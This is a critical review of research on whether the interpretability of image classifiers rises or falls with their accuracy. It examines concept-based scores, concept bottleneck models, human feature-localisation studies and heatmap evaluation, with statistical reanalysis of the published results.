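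Shen and colleagues also tracked IIS in a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B during training. It was high at the very start because the concept-based classifier and the ordinary one were about equally inaccurate, and the retention rate is 100% when both perform at chance. They accept this but argue that it doesn't affect the use of IIS on finished networks. Later in training, IIS rose gradually with accuracy. MIS fell slowly over the same stage in the ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues trained, so the two scores moved in opposite directions even for the same design trained on the same images.

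### Why accurate networks retain more

Accuracy enters IIS directly, as the denominator of the retention rate. This cannot explain the positive correlation by itself, since a larger denominator lowers a ratio. But if two networks lose the same number of percentage points in translation, the more accurate one loses a smaller share of its accuracy. ViT-B loses 2.08 points. With the same loss, ViT-L would retain 97.64% of its accuracy, slightly more than ViT-B. It actually loses only 1.14 points and retains 98.70%, so its higher starting accuracy accounts for about a sixth of the difference in retention between the two. The more accurate Swin networks also lose fewer points, with losses of 2.74, 2.05 and 1.73 from the least to the most accurate of the three.

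More accurate networks do lose less accuracy when their representations are translated into concepts, but this may have nothing to do with the concepts. If a network already separates the classes widely, they will probably stay separate in almost any new description of the representation, including a meaningless one.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a version of this for concepts whose directions are random. Let d be the number of entries in the representation and k the number of random concepts. The average squared error in reproducing an output of the original linear classifier is then at most

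E(k) ≤ λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

where w holds the classifier's weights and λ is the representation's largest variance in any direction. Once there are as many random concepts as entries, the classifier loses nothing. ResNet-50's representation has 2,048 entries and the text library has 4,751 concepts, so before sparsification the list could preserve the whole representation whatever the concepts meant. The theorem doesn't cover the step that sets numbers to zero.

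Experiments show that the problem also occurs in practice. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random directions on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a bird dataset and a synthetic dataset. As they added more random directions, accuracy approached that of the original network. Layers trained on real concepts were only marginally more accurate than layers with the same number of random directions.

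Their synthetic dataset shows how misleading the retained accuracy can be. Its images show simple objects such as red striped squares, so the correct concepts for each image are known. One concept layer learnt its concepts from CLIP's ratings, much as Shen and colleagues' text library does. A classifier trained on that layer's output was 99% accurate. When Schmalwasser and colleagues instead applied the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes, which treats each score as describing the concept it is named after, accuracy fell to 54%. The trained classifier had learnt to predict the class from patterns in the concept scores, even where the scores were wrong about the concepts.

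Researchers call this leakage, meaning that a concept score contains information that helps predict the class but does not belong to the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly affect a model's performance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found strong leakage in LF-CBM, whose method of collecting text concepts Shen and colleagues adopted. Replacing LF-CBM's predicted concepts with the true ones sharply lowered its accuracy, although more accurate concepts should have raised it.

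The last column of the ResNet table raises the same suspicion about IIS. For that test, Shen and colleagues first removed the concepts that best matched each image, leaving the classifier with the worst matches. The scores fell by more than half, but the networks stayed in the same order. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that the correlation is robust. It could equally mean that the ranking depends on how well a network separates the classes, and very little on whether the concepts describe the image.

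Sparsity makes random concepts less useful on at least some tasks. Srivastava and colleagues limited classifiers to an average of five concepts per class. On ImageNet, random concepts then gave 41.49% accuracy and LF-CBM's concepts 60.30%. On birds, however, random concepts were more accurate, at 68.91% compared with 53.51%. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) also found that stronger sparsity generally lowered accuracy with random concepts, but concluded that sparsity cannot stop a classifier from misusing concepts that belong to other classes.

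These studies criticise the family of methods that includes IIS, but none tests IIS itself. Nobody appears to have independently repeated Shen and colleagues' comparison or run the most informative control, which would be to compute IIS for the same 14 networks with random directions in place of concepts. If IIS still correlated just as strongly with accuracy, the concepts would contribute nothing to the correlation.

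IIS does show that the information an accurate network uses for classification fits into a shorter list of numbers with less loss. A developer who wants a classifier that works through concepts therefore has good reason to start from an accurate network. Shen and colleagues did not test whether people could follow such a classifier. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* did test people, and found no significant correlation between human scores and ImageNet accuracy across six vision models.

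### Fine-tuning to raise the score

To test whether raising the score makes a network more accurate, Shen and colleagues trained networks further with a second classifier attached:

loss = error of the ordinary classifier + error of a classifier that reads a sparse list

Computing the real IIS at every step would take too long, so they simplified it. The second classifier reads 200 directions that the training procedure is free to choose, at a single sparsity of 0.1. No concept library is involved, and 180 of the 200 numbers remain for each image. The ordinary classifier's accuracy rose in all four networks they tried:

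| Network | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 75.66% | 77.36% |
| Swin-T | 81.46% | 81.80% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.42% | 82.63% |
| ViT-B | 80.58% | 81.07% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that interpretability and accuracy promote each other. But their networks also received 200 more epochs of training with label smoothing, which softens the correct answers, and CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. Both are standard techniques for improving generalisation. They report no network that had the same extra training without the second classifier, so the gains could come partly or wholly from the extra training.

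A shorter experiment with ResNet-50 gives some idea of how much sparsity contributes. All four networks in it had the second classifier and trained for 100 epochs:

| Sparsity | Accuracy | Gain over the original 75.66% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 76.62% | 0.96 points |
| 0.1 | 77.07% | 1.41 points |
| 0.5 | 76.95% | 1.29 points |
| 0.9 | 76.67% | 1.01 points |

Without any sparsity, the network achieved about two thirds of the largest accuracy gain, and accuracy peaked at the mildest sparsity setting. The sparsest version, whose lists would be the easiest to read, was only 0.05 points more accurate than the version with no sparsity, a difference of 25 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. If interpretability were driving the improvement, one would expect accuracy to keep rising past the mildest setting, at least for a while, as the lists got shorter.

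Sparsity therefore accounts for at most 0.45 points of the improvement, and the paper reports no repeated runs that would show whether this difference is reliable. Shen and colleagues suggest that the second classifier acts as regularisation, a constraint that discourages needlessly complex solutions. This is plausible, but the regularisation would work equally well if nobody could interpret the 200 directions.

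The original IIS, computed with real concepts, also changed very little during the 200 epochs:

| Epoch | Accuracy | Simplified score | Original IIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 75.66% | 0.9654 | 0.9533 |
| 40 | 76.44% | 0.9776 | 0.9573 |
| 200 | 77.36% | 0.9805 | 0.9583 |

More than half of the accuracy gain came after epoch 40, when IIS rose by only 0.001. Since IIS tends to be higher in more accurate networks, its small rise could be a result of the accuracy gain rather than the cause.

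### Comparison with concept bottleneck models on birds

Shen and colleagues also compared their concept-based classifiers with concept bottleneck models (CBMs), which researchers train from the start to predict human-labelled concepts, such as "has a red wing", and then work out the class from them. On the bird dataset, Shen and colleagues matched or slightly beat the best of them:

| Method | Image network | Concepts | Accuracy |
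| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBM | ResNet-101 | 112 | 75.90% |
| CEM | ResNet-101 | 112 | 79.60% |
| ECBM | ResNet-101 | 112 | 81.20% |
| Shen and colleagues | ViT-L | 123 | 81.30% |
| ECBM, rerun by Shen and colleagues | not stated | 247 | 83.21% |
| Shen and colleagues | ViT-L | 247 | 83.50% |

CEM (concept embedding model) and ECBM (energy-based CBM) are more flexible versions of the basic model. The figures in the first three rows match those in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2024), which used ResNet-101 throughout. ViT-L is a much stronger network, and the choice of network matters far more here than the choice of method. With ViT-B instead of ViT-L, Shen and colleagues' own method drops from 83.51% to 69.14%. With ResNet-101, the full representation reaches only 67.13%, even before it is translated into concepts. However, Shen and colleagues train only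 the final classifier, which takes much less computation than training the whole network on birds, as the bottleneck models do.

Comparing the method with LF-CBM on the same networks is a fairer test. Shen and colleagues' method was more accurate by 0.17 points with ViT-B and by 0.68 points with ViT-L.

ECBM's accuracy also doesn't show how well a model can do with concepts alone. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) notes that ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

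In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of the other bottleneck models' accuracy on birds the concepts can explain. The best classifier given only the human annotations for each photograph identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, while published bottleneck models exceed 70%. Only one person labelled each photograph, so the annotations are noisy and 37.5% is not a strict limit. But much of the remaining accuracy seems to come from cues to the species as a whole. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted a network to judging each concept from a small patch of the image, the accuracy they could recover from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%.

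They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In CEM, this lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Someone reading the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change. Saralajew and colleagues warn against reading too much into accuracy differences on this dataset, and Shen and colleagues' leads over ECBM are only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

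## Human tests of large pretrained vision models

IIS involves no human participants, and MIS only simulates people's answers to one kind of test. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Julien Colin, Lore Goetschalckx, Nuria Oliver and Thomas Serre went back to testing people, using features from six vision transformers. People understood a network trained on labelled images best, ahead of four more widely used pretrained models. The researchers found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance and concluded that the two are largely unrelated. But with only six models, the results are also compatible with a strong trade-off.

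### A flaw in the two-image test

Colin and colleagues noticed that people can often choose correctly between the two new images by elimination, even if they don't know what the unit detects. For example, if the weakly activating images all show corn and so does one of the new images, the answer must be the other one.

To measure the effect, they replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range (25,000th out of 50,000), which reveal almost nothing about it. Scores should have dropped to 50%. Instead, 62 people scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 46 people scored 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. In the original test, Zimmermann and colleagues had found ResNet-50 slightly easier to understand:

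| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Difference as a share of the room for improvement | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Colin and colleagues subtract the second row from the first and conclude that the ranking reverses. But ResNet-50 had less room to improve, since its baseline was 60%. Dividing each difference by the distance from the baseline to 100% gives a near tie. So ResNet-50's original lead of three points means very little, but there is no good evidence that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable. MIS probably has the same flaw, because its formula also uses similarity to the weakly activating images.

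### Neurons compared with dictionary directions

The group had encountered this problem in an earlier study, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), which compared how well people understand single neurons and learnt directions. For each of 80 neurons per network, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to find ten directions that together reproduce the layer's activity on those images. They then tested people on either the neuron or the direction that was most often the strongest.

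After a first experiment, they changed the test to make elimination harder. Where possible, the weakly activating images now came from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, so that fish appeared alongside fish. Across three experiments they recruited 481 people:

| Network and test | Neurons | Directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, original test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
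| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Directions were easier to understand every time. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* similarly reports that, in AlexNet, principal components (the directions in which a layer's activity varies most) gave better explanations than neurons.

The choice between neurons and directions also changes which network looks more interpretable. ResNet-50 is more accurate than VGG16 (76% against 72% on ImageNet), and people understood its directions better. They did not differ significantly in how well they understood the two networks' neurons, and VGG16 had scored higher on MIS. The researchers found that ResNet-50's directions are spread across more neurons, which would make its neurons harder to read. If accurate networks generally spread their features more widely, some of the negative correlation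 between accuracy and MIS could come from scoring units instead of features. Two networks are too few to establish that. The researchers also found that people could still solve some of the matched trials by category.

### Localizability and semanticity

The 2026 study therefore dropped the two-image test and used features from sparse autoencoders. For each model, Colin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the last layer's outputs for the 1.28 million ImageNet training images. They then picked the three features that contributed most to the model's classification of each of 559 photographs, using the same photographs for every model. This gave 1,677 trials per model, covering between 545 and 1,305 different features because some features were important for several photographs. This selection ensures that people are tested on features the model relies on.

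Participants saw a synthetic image that strongly activates the feature, nine photographs that do the same, and a heatmap of where it fires in each photograph. They then did one of two tasks:

- **Localizability.** The participant clicks on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to fire.
- **Semanticity.** The participant writes a short description of the feature and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. A program scores the description's plausibility, which is how well it matches the image regions where the feature fires most. It also scores agreement, meaning how similar different people's descriptions of the feature are.

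About 440 people took part. The researchers analysed some 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

The localizability score compares each click with a heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a heatmap value no higher than the clicked pixel's, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's average value. Then:

score = 0.5 · p/m, if p < m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

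If the average value ranks above 70% of pixels and the clicked pixel ranks above 91%, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.30, or 0.85. A click on a pixel of average value always scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance.

However, the expected score from random clicking is 0.75 − m/2, which is 0.5 when m is 0.5 but only 0.4 when m is 0.7. A feature that fires in one small spot tends to have a high m, because a few very high values pull the average above the value of most pixels. The scoring therefore puts such features at a slight disadvantage, so it cannot explain why models with more of them did better.

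A larger concern is that people don't click at random. Someone who ignored the explanation and clicked on the main object would probably score above 0.5 whenever the feature fires on that object. The researchers do not report running the clicking task with uninformative explanations, the control that exposed the flaw in the two-image test.

### Results for the six models

Two of the models, ViT-S and ViT-B, learnt from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, meaning models pretrained on very large datasets for use in many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learnt from images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone. All but the smaller ViT-S are of about the same size. The accuracy and similarity figures below come from a conference abstract on the same models by Colin, Oliver and Serre, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

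| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Coarse similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S | 78.2% | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 47.5% |
| ViT-B | 78.9% | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 50.6% |
| CLIP | 78.2% | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 50.7% |
| SigLIP | 80.0% | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 40.8% |
| DINOv2 | 84.0% | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 41.9% |
| DINOv3 | 83.9% | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 43.3% |

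(Localizability is multiplied by 100. Plausibility for mismatched descriptions averages 0.19.)

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on every interpretability measure. ViT-S did too, but it led CLIP and DINOv3 by less than a point in localizability. The evidence that foundation models are harder to understand than supervised ones of the same size therefore comes from a single network, ViT-B.

ViT-B's lead also depends on the heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method, ViT-B's advantage over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. ViT-B's lead in plausibility was steadier. The main scorer was a CLIP model, which is a concern in a comparison that includes CLIP, but ViT-B stayed ahead of the four foundation models under six other scorers.

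People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They felt surest about DINOv2's features, which had the lowest localizability and agreement.

The sparse autoencoders may have favoured the supervised models. They captured about 71% of the variation in the two supervised models' outputs, compared with 80% for DINOv2, 82% for DINOv3 and 90% for SigLIP. The researchers argue that this can't explain the results because the models with the worst autoencoders did best, but an autoencoder that captures less may leave out the parts that are hardest to understand. Across the six models, the correlation between the share captured and plausibility is −0.94. This is stronger than any correlation the researchers found between interpretability and performance, though it doesn't show that the autoencoders caused the differences in plausibility.

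### Correlations with performance

Colin and colleagues compared the interpretability scores with three kinds of performance: ImageNet accuracy, segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image) and perceptual grouping (telling which parts of an image belong to the same object). They also compared them with several other properties of the models. The table gives the main coefficients:

| | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
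| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Perceptual grouping | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Fine similarity judgments | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Coarse similarity judgments | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Only the results in the last two rows are statistically significant. The researchers infer that interpretability is "orthogonal" to task performance, neither reducing it nor rising with it, but this goes well beyond the data.

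With six models, Pearson's coefficient has to be beyond about ±0.81 to be significant, and Spearman's beyond about ±0.88. A correlation of −0.77 falls short, but would be a strong trade-off if real. The usual 95% confidence interval around −0.48 runs from about −0.93 to 0.54, and the one around −0.77 from about −0.97 to 0.11. The study is therefore fairly good evidence against a strong positive relationship with classification or segmentation, but almost none against a strong negative one. For perceptual grouping, the interval is too wide to exclude much in either direction.

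Testing more models would help, but testing more people would hardly make a difference, since each model's score is already based on many trials. Detecting a true correlation of −0.5 four times out of five would take about 29 models. The survey of 835 classifiers found a clearly significant correlation of about −0.5 between accuracy and MIS. The coefficient for localizability here is almost the same, so the two studies differ far more in sample size than in result.

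The researchers also interpret similar coefficients inconsistently. They describe the rankings from their two heatmap methods as highly correlated based on a coefficient of 0.71 (p = 0.11). By that standard, the coefficient of −0.77 (p = 0.07) should also count as a correlation.

Another problem is that the paper labels its coefficients as Spearman's, but those for accuracy and for the fine and coarse similarity judgments match Pearson's when recalculated from the published scores. The conference abstract labels them as Pearson's. With Spearman's, localizability has a correlation of −0.75 with accuracy and 0.77 with coarse similarity, so the contrast between a property that predicts interpretability and one that doesn't nearly disappears. These values are also fragile, because DINOv3 and CLIP are only 0.1 points apart in localizability, and swapping their ranks changes the two coefficients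 to −0.55 and 0.60.

The second heatmap method gives results closer to the researchers' view. Its localizability scores have a Pearson correlation of only −0.15 with accuracy but still 0.77 with coarse similarity.

DINOv2 and DINOv3 are equally accurate, but their localizability differs by almost nine points. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how well people can locate a model's features, even if people tend to locate them less well in more accurate models. No other group appears to have repeated this comparison, and Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) call the existing work comparing models "thin" in their position paper, *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*.

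### Locality and coarse similarity

Locality is the degree to which a feature fires in only a small part of an image. Colin and colleagues measured it on the heatmaps with a formula known as Hoyer sparsity:

H = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of pixels and xᵢ is the heatmap's value at pixel i. With four pixels, the values 1, 0, 0, 0 give an H of 1, and four equal values give 0. Two equal values and two zeros give 0.59, whether or not the nonzero pixels are next to each other.

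Locality plausibly helps because people can more easily tell what a feature responds to when it fires only on a dog's ear than when it fires across half the scene. Scattered activity causes similar trouble, and *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes features that are hard to explain because they fire on patches all over the image. Hoyer sparsity does not detect scattering, so Colin and colleagues added a second measure based on how well the heatmaps compress. The results were in the same direction but were significant only for agreement (−0.88, where lower values of the measure mean more compressible heatmaps).

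However, participants saw the same heatmaps that were used to measure locality. If the heatmap method works badly on a model, the maps will be blurry, which lowers the model's locality score and gives people a worse explanation. The correlation could then reflect the quality of the explanations as much as the features. Scoring the clicks against other heatmaps doesn't remove this problem, because people had still learnt the features from the original ones.

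Coarse similarity measures whether a model groups things as people do. People see three images and choose the odd one out, and the score is how often the model makes the same choice (33% by chance). On coarse judgments between broad categories, such as animals and plants, the six models agreed with people 41% to 51% of the time. On fine judgments between similar-looking images, they agreed 84% to 88% of the time, and this agreement did not correlate significantly with interpretability. In a second dataset of coarse judgments, the correlations were positive (0.60 to 0.71) but not significant.

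The researchers calculated 33 correlations with interpretability across all the properties they examined. One or two should be significant by chance, and seven were, so some of them are probably real. But only the correlation of 0.99 between locality and plausibility would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The researchers acknowledge that locality and coarse similarity may vary together, in which case six models are too few to separate their effects.

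### DINOv3 and a fine-tuned DINOv2

DINOv3 matters because its developers deliberately encouraged local features. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, found that as they trained a very large model for longer, its classification kept improving but its segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps. The model's representation of each image patch was becoming similar to those of unrelated patches. They fixed this with a method called Gram anchoring, which adds a term to the training loss:

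loss = ‖X Xᵀ − Y Yᵀ‖²

The rows of X are the current model's representations of an image's patches, scaled to length 1, and the rows of Y are the corresponding representations from an earlier stage of training. X Xᵀ therefore gives the similarity between every pair of patches, and the term penalises changes in these similarities since the earlier stage. Segmentation improved within 10,000 steps, with little effect on most measures of whole-image performance.

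If Gram anchoring is also why people understand DINOv3 better than DINOv2, developers could make models more interpretable without losing accuracy. The first version of *Capability ≠ Interpretability* stated this explanation as fact, but the later version says only that the pattern is "consistent with" it. The caution is justified because the two models differ in many other ways. DINOv3 learnt from a new collection of 1.7 billion images, and *UltraBench 2* (2026) notes that the smaller DINOv3 models, including the one in the human test, are distilled from the large one (trained to imitate it).

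Gram anchoring also doesn't improve every kind of locality. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a variant that anchors patch similarities to a differently trained model. This made patches much easier to match between views of the same image in a ViT-B. In the larger ViT-L, it made colour and texture easier to recover from the deep layers but didn't consistently improve matching. Both properties are different from a feature firing in one small area.

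A smaller experiment changed a model directly and did find a trade-off. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, gave 119 people the clicking task with DINOv2, DINOv3 and a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to match human similarity judgments:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Fine similarity | Localizability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
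| DINOv2 | 84.0% | 86.8% | 71.2 |
| DINOv3 | 83.9% | 87.8% | 78.1 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 77.0% | 95.5% | 86.8 |

Fine-tuning raised localizability by almost 16 points and lowered accuracy by 7. The features became visibly more local but less rich, and the researchers suggest the greater locality could explain the drop in accuracy. The difference between DINOv2 and DINOv3 was not statistically significant in this experiment, which weakens the case that DINOv3 is an exception.

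The fine-tuning used fine similarity judgments, the kind that showed no significant correlation with interpretability across the six models. Training for a property can therefore make a model much easier to understand even when that property has little apparent connection with interpretability across existing models. But this result comes from one model, which was not compared with a DINOv2 fine-tuned on the same images for some other purpose, so it is unclear how much of either change came from the human judgments.

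## Heatmap quality, accuracy and adversarial robustness

In the clicking task, the choice of heatmap method changed how the models ranked. Many studies score heatmaps directly, without participants. Some find better heatmaps in more accurate networks. But in the largest comparisons, beyond a certain accuracy, more accurate ImageNet networks relied less on the parts of a picture that people pick out. Heatmap quality is more clearly linked to another kind of generalisation, resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors.

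### Making and scoring a heatmap

The simplest heatmap is the gradient. It gives, for each pixel, how much the score for the predicted class would change if the pixel changed slightly. Gradients tend to look speckled, so a method called SmoothGrad adds random noise to the picture many times and averages the maps. Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead:

w_k = average of ∂z/∂A_k over all positions

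map = max(Σ w_k A_k, 0)

Here A_k is the output grid of channel k and z is the score for the class. A channel gets more weight if raising its output would raise the class score. The map is only as fine as the channel's grid, so it looks blurry when enlarged. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below according to how much each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels.

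Most scores measure how much the heatmap overlaps a region that ought to matter, such as the object. One score is the share of the heatmap's positive total that falls inside the region. Another is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random pixel inside the region has a higher value than a random pixel outside it. Suppose a picture has two bird pixels with values 0.9 and 0.4, and three background pixels with values 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The share is 1.3/2.1, or 62%. The bird pixel has the higher value in five of the six possible bird-background pairs, so the AUC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

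Pixel deletion tests a heatmap without a predefined region, by removing pixels in order of their heatmap value and running the network again. If the heatmap is right, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-valued pixels are removed first and slowly when the lowest-valued ones are. But images with missing pixels are unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may fall partly because the network is unfamiliar with such images.

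These two kinds of score can disagree even when the heatmap is correct. If a network identifies fish by the anglers' fingers, a correct heatmap will highlight the fingers, so it will score well on deletion and badly on overlap with the fish.

### Identical predictions, different heatmaps

A heatmap score can also change when the network's predictions stay the same. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) built two classifiers on the same frozen network, and the two gave identical predictions for every input. They scored both classifiers with the grid pointing game, which joins pictures of different classes into a grid and measures how much of each class's heatmap falls on the picture of that class. One classifier scored 65.7% and the other 11.9%.

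The trick works because classifiers usually turn their class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores:

exp(y_c + δ) / Σ exp(y_k + δ) = exp(y_c) / Σ exp(y_k)

Class probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 8 and 6. Adding the same vector to every class's weights therefore shifts all the scores equally and changes no prediction. But each class's heatmap now includes the added vector's contribution, which is unrelated to that class. As with the rotated AlexNet, the interpretability score changes while accuracy stays the same on any data.

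Cross-entropy, the standard loss for softmax, doesn't favour any of these equivalent classifiers. Binary cross-entropy does, because it treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so raising all the scores together increases the loss. Gairola and colleagues trained final classifiers with both losses on frozen networks. With LRP heatmaps, switching from cross-entropy to binary cross-entropy raised the grid score from 52% to 92% for a ResNet-50 pretrained by the DINO method, and from 19% to 51% for a CLIP model. The final classifier contains less than 10% of the weights, but how it was trained affected the heatmaps more than the choice of pretraining method did.

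For vision transformers, the paper gives accuracy as well:

| Pretraining of ViT-B/16 | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, binary cross-entropy | Gain in localisation score (three heatmap methods) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled images | 73.2% | 72.8% | 0.7, 15.7 and 0.4 points |
| DINO | 77.2% | 77.6% | 5.3, 11.7 and 4.8 points |
| MoCo v3 | 76.3% | 75.1% | 3.8, 4.4 and 3.3 points |

Localisation improved in all nine cases, while accuracy went up once and down twice.

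A larger classifier can improve both accuracy and heatmap quality. When Gairola and colleagues replaced the single final layer of a DINO ResNet-50 with three layers designed to give faithful heatmaps, its accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.1% and its grid score from 70% to 89%. When they used three ordinary layers instead, grid scores on ImageNet consistently fell. So any study that compares heatmaps across networks is partly comparing their final layers.

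### Accuracy and overlap with the object

In *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, Jia, Frank and colleagues at the University of Waikato made such a comparison with seven image classifiers, from AlexNet to DenseNet. They trained the classifiers on two tasks, telling apart 200 bird species and recognising photographs that contain kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer. They then made heatmaps with four methods and computed the AUC against boxes drawn around the birds and experts' outlines of the trees. Accuracy and AUC were positively correlated for every method, with Pearson's r from 0.52 to 0.75 on birds and from 0.67 to 0.79 on trees.

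They call this a strong correlation, but with seven networks r has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, and only one of the eight values does. The bird result also depends on AlexNet, which had poor heatmaps and was the least accurate network (49.5%, with the next at 61.4%). Without AlexNet, the four correlations, recalculated from the published scores, are −0.03, 0.13, −0.52 and 0.15. The tree result depends less on one network, since all four correlations stay positive without DenseNet, the most accurate network on trees. But the test set had only 108 photographs, and the best and worst networks differed by six correct answers. Most of the AUCs on trees were between 0.5 and 0.6, so the heatmaps were only slightly better than chance at picking out the trees.

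Jia and colleagues also followed each network through 50 epochs of training. Accuracy and AUC were positively correlated for every network, with coefficients from 0.21 to 0.97. They then used heatmaps to help choose which epoch's network to keep, scoring each candidate by a weighted average of accuracy and AUC on a small validation set. With the best weighting, test accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.9 points for six of the seven designs and did not rise for the other. These gains are probably overestimates, because the best weighting was picked after seeing the test results. Choosing by AUC alone gave worse networks than choosing by accuracy in six of the seven designs.

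*Is Attention Interpretation?*, the study with 100 repetitions per configuration, involves no differences between architectures. It used sets of 250 items, such as handwritten digits, where the answer depended on whether the set contained certain items. The networks combine the items in a weighted average, and these attention weights serve as the heatmap. Because the researchers built the sets, they knew which items mattered and could compute an exact AUC.

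| Data | One kind of item present | Both of two kinds present | Exactly one of two kinds present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random numbers | 0 (all runs perfect) | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Handwritten digits | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Cell measurements | 0 (all runs perfect) | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The table gives Spearman's coefficient between accuracy and AUC. The two correlate substantially in only two of the nine tasks, both of which use the simplest data. *Is Attention Interpretation?* found AUCs that differed by as much as 0.83 even among the most accurate tenth of a single configuration's runs. A developer who selects for accuracy could therefore easily end up with a network whose attention is misleading. Averaging the attention of 20 networks from several configurations removed nearly all the bad maps in most tasks.

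Evidence from other kinds of model is more favourable but confounded. In *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, Liu and Udell (2020) lowered the accuracy of logistic regression and tree-based models on 25 datasets by giving them less training data. As accuracy fell, the models' rankings of the most important variables became less stable across resamplings of the data. But less data makes any estimate less stable, so accuracy may have had no effect. The study also did not test neural networks, and a stable ranking can still be wrong.

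### Do accurate networks look where people look?

A box around an object doesn't show which parts of it people use to recognise it, so Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used data from ClickMe, an online game in which players mark the parts of a picture that best help a partner recognise the object. They compared maps of the players' marks with the gradient heatmaps of 84 ImageNet networks. They computed Spearman's coefficient between the two maps for each picture, averaged the results, and divided the average by 0.66, the agreement between two halves of the players.

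The best match was DenseNet121, at 38%. Among networks more accurate than that, the match got worse as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, matched people only 22%, the same as BagNet33, which has an accuracy of 63%. The trend was similar on a smaller set of maps from a game in which both players were human. (In ClickMe the partner is a VGG16 network, so the players may have learnt to mark what helps VGG16.)

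All the scores are low, and Fel and colleagues ran a control that makes them look worse. People tend to mark the middle of the picture, so the researchers averaged all the ClickMe maps into one and compared that fixed map with each individual map. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched the individual maps better than the average did. The same problem affects comparisons with eye movements. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that when people were describing a picture, a map favouring the centre predicted where they looked better than any of its trained models did.

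The decline could also come from the heatmaps, if plain gradients describe newer designs less well. Fel and colleagues found some evidence against this in an experiment that didn't use the networks' heatmaps. They showed 199 people pictures with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible, and gave them about half a second to decide whether each contained an animal. The networks did the same task. Again, the more accurate networks tended to be less like people in how quickly their answers improved with more visible pixels, and BagNet33 was the closest match.

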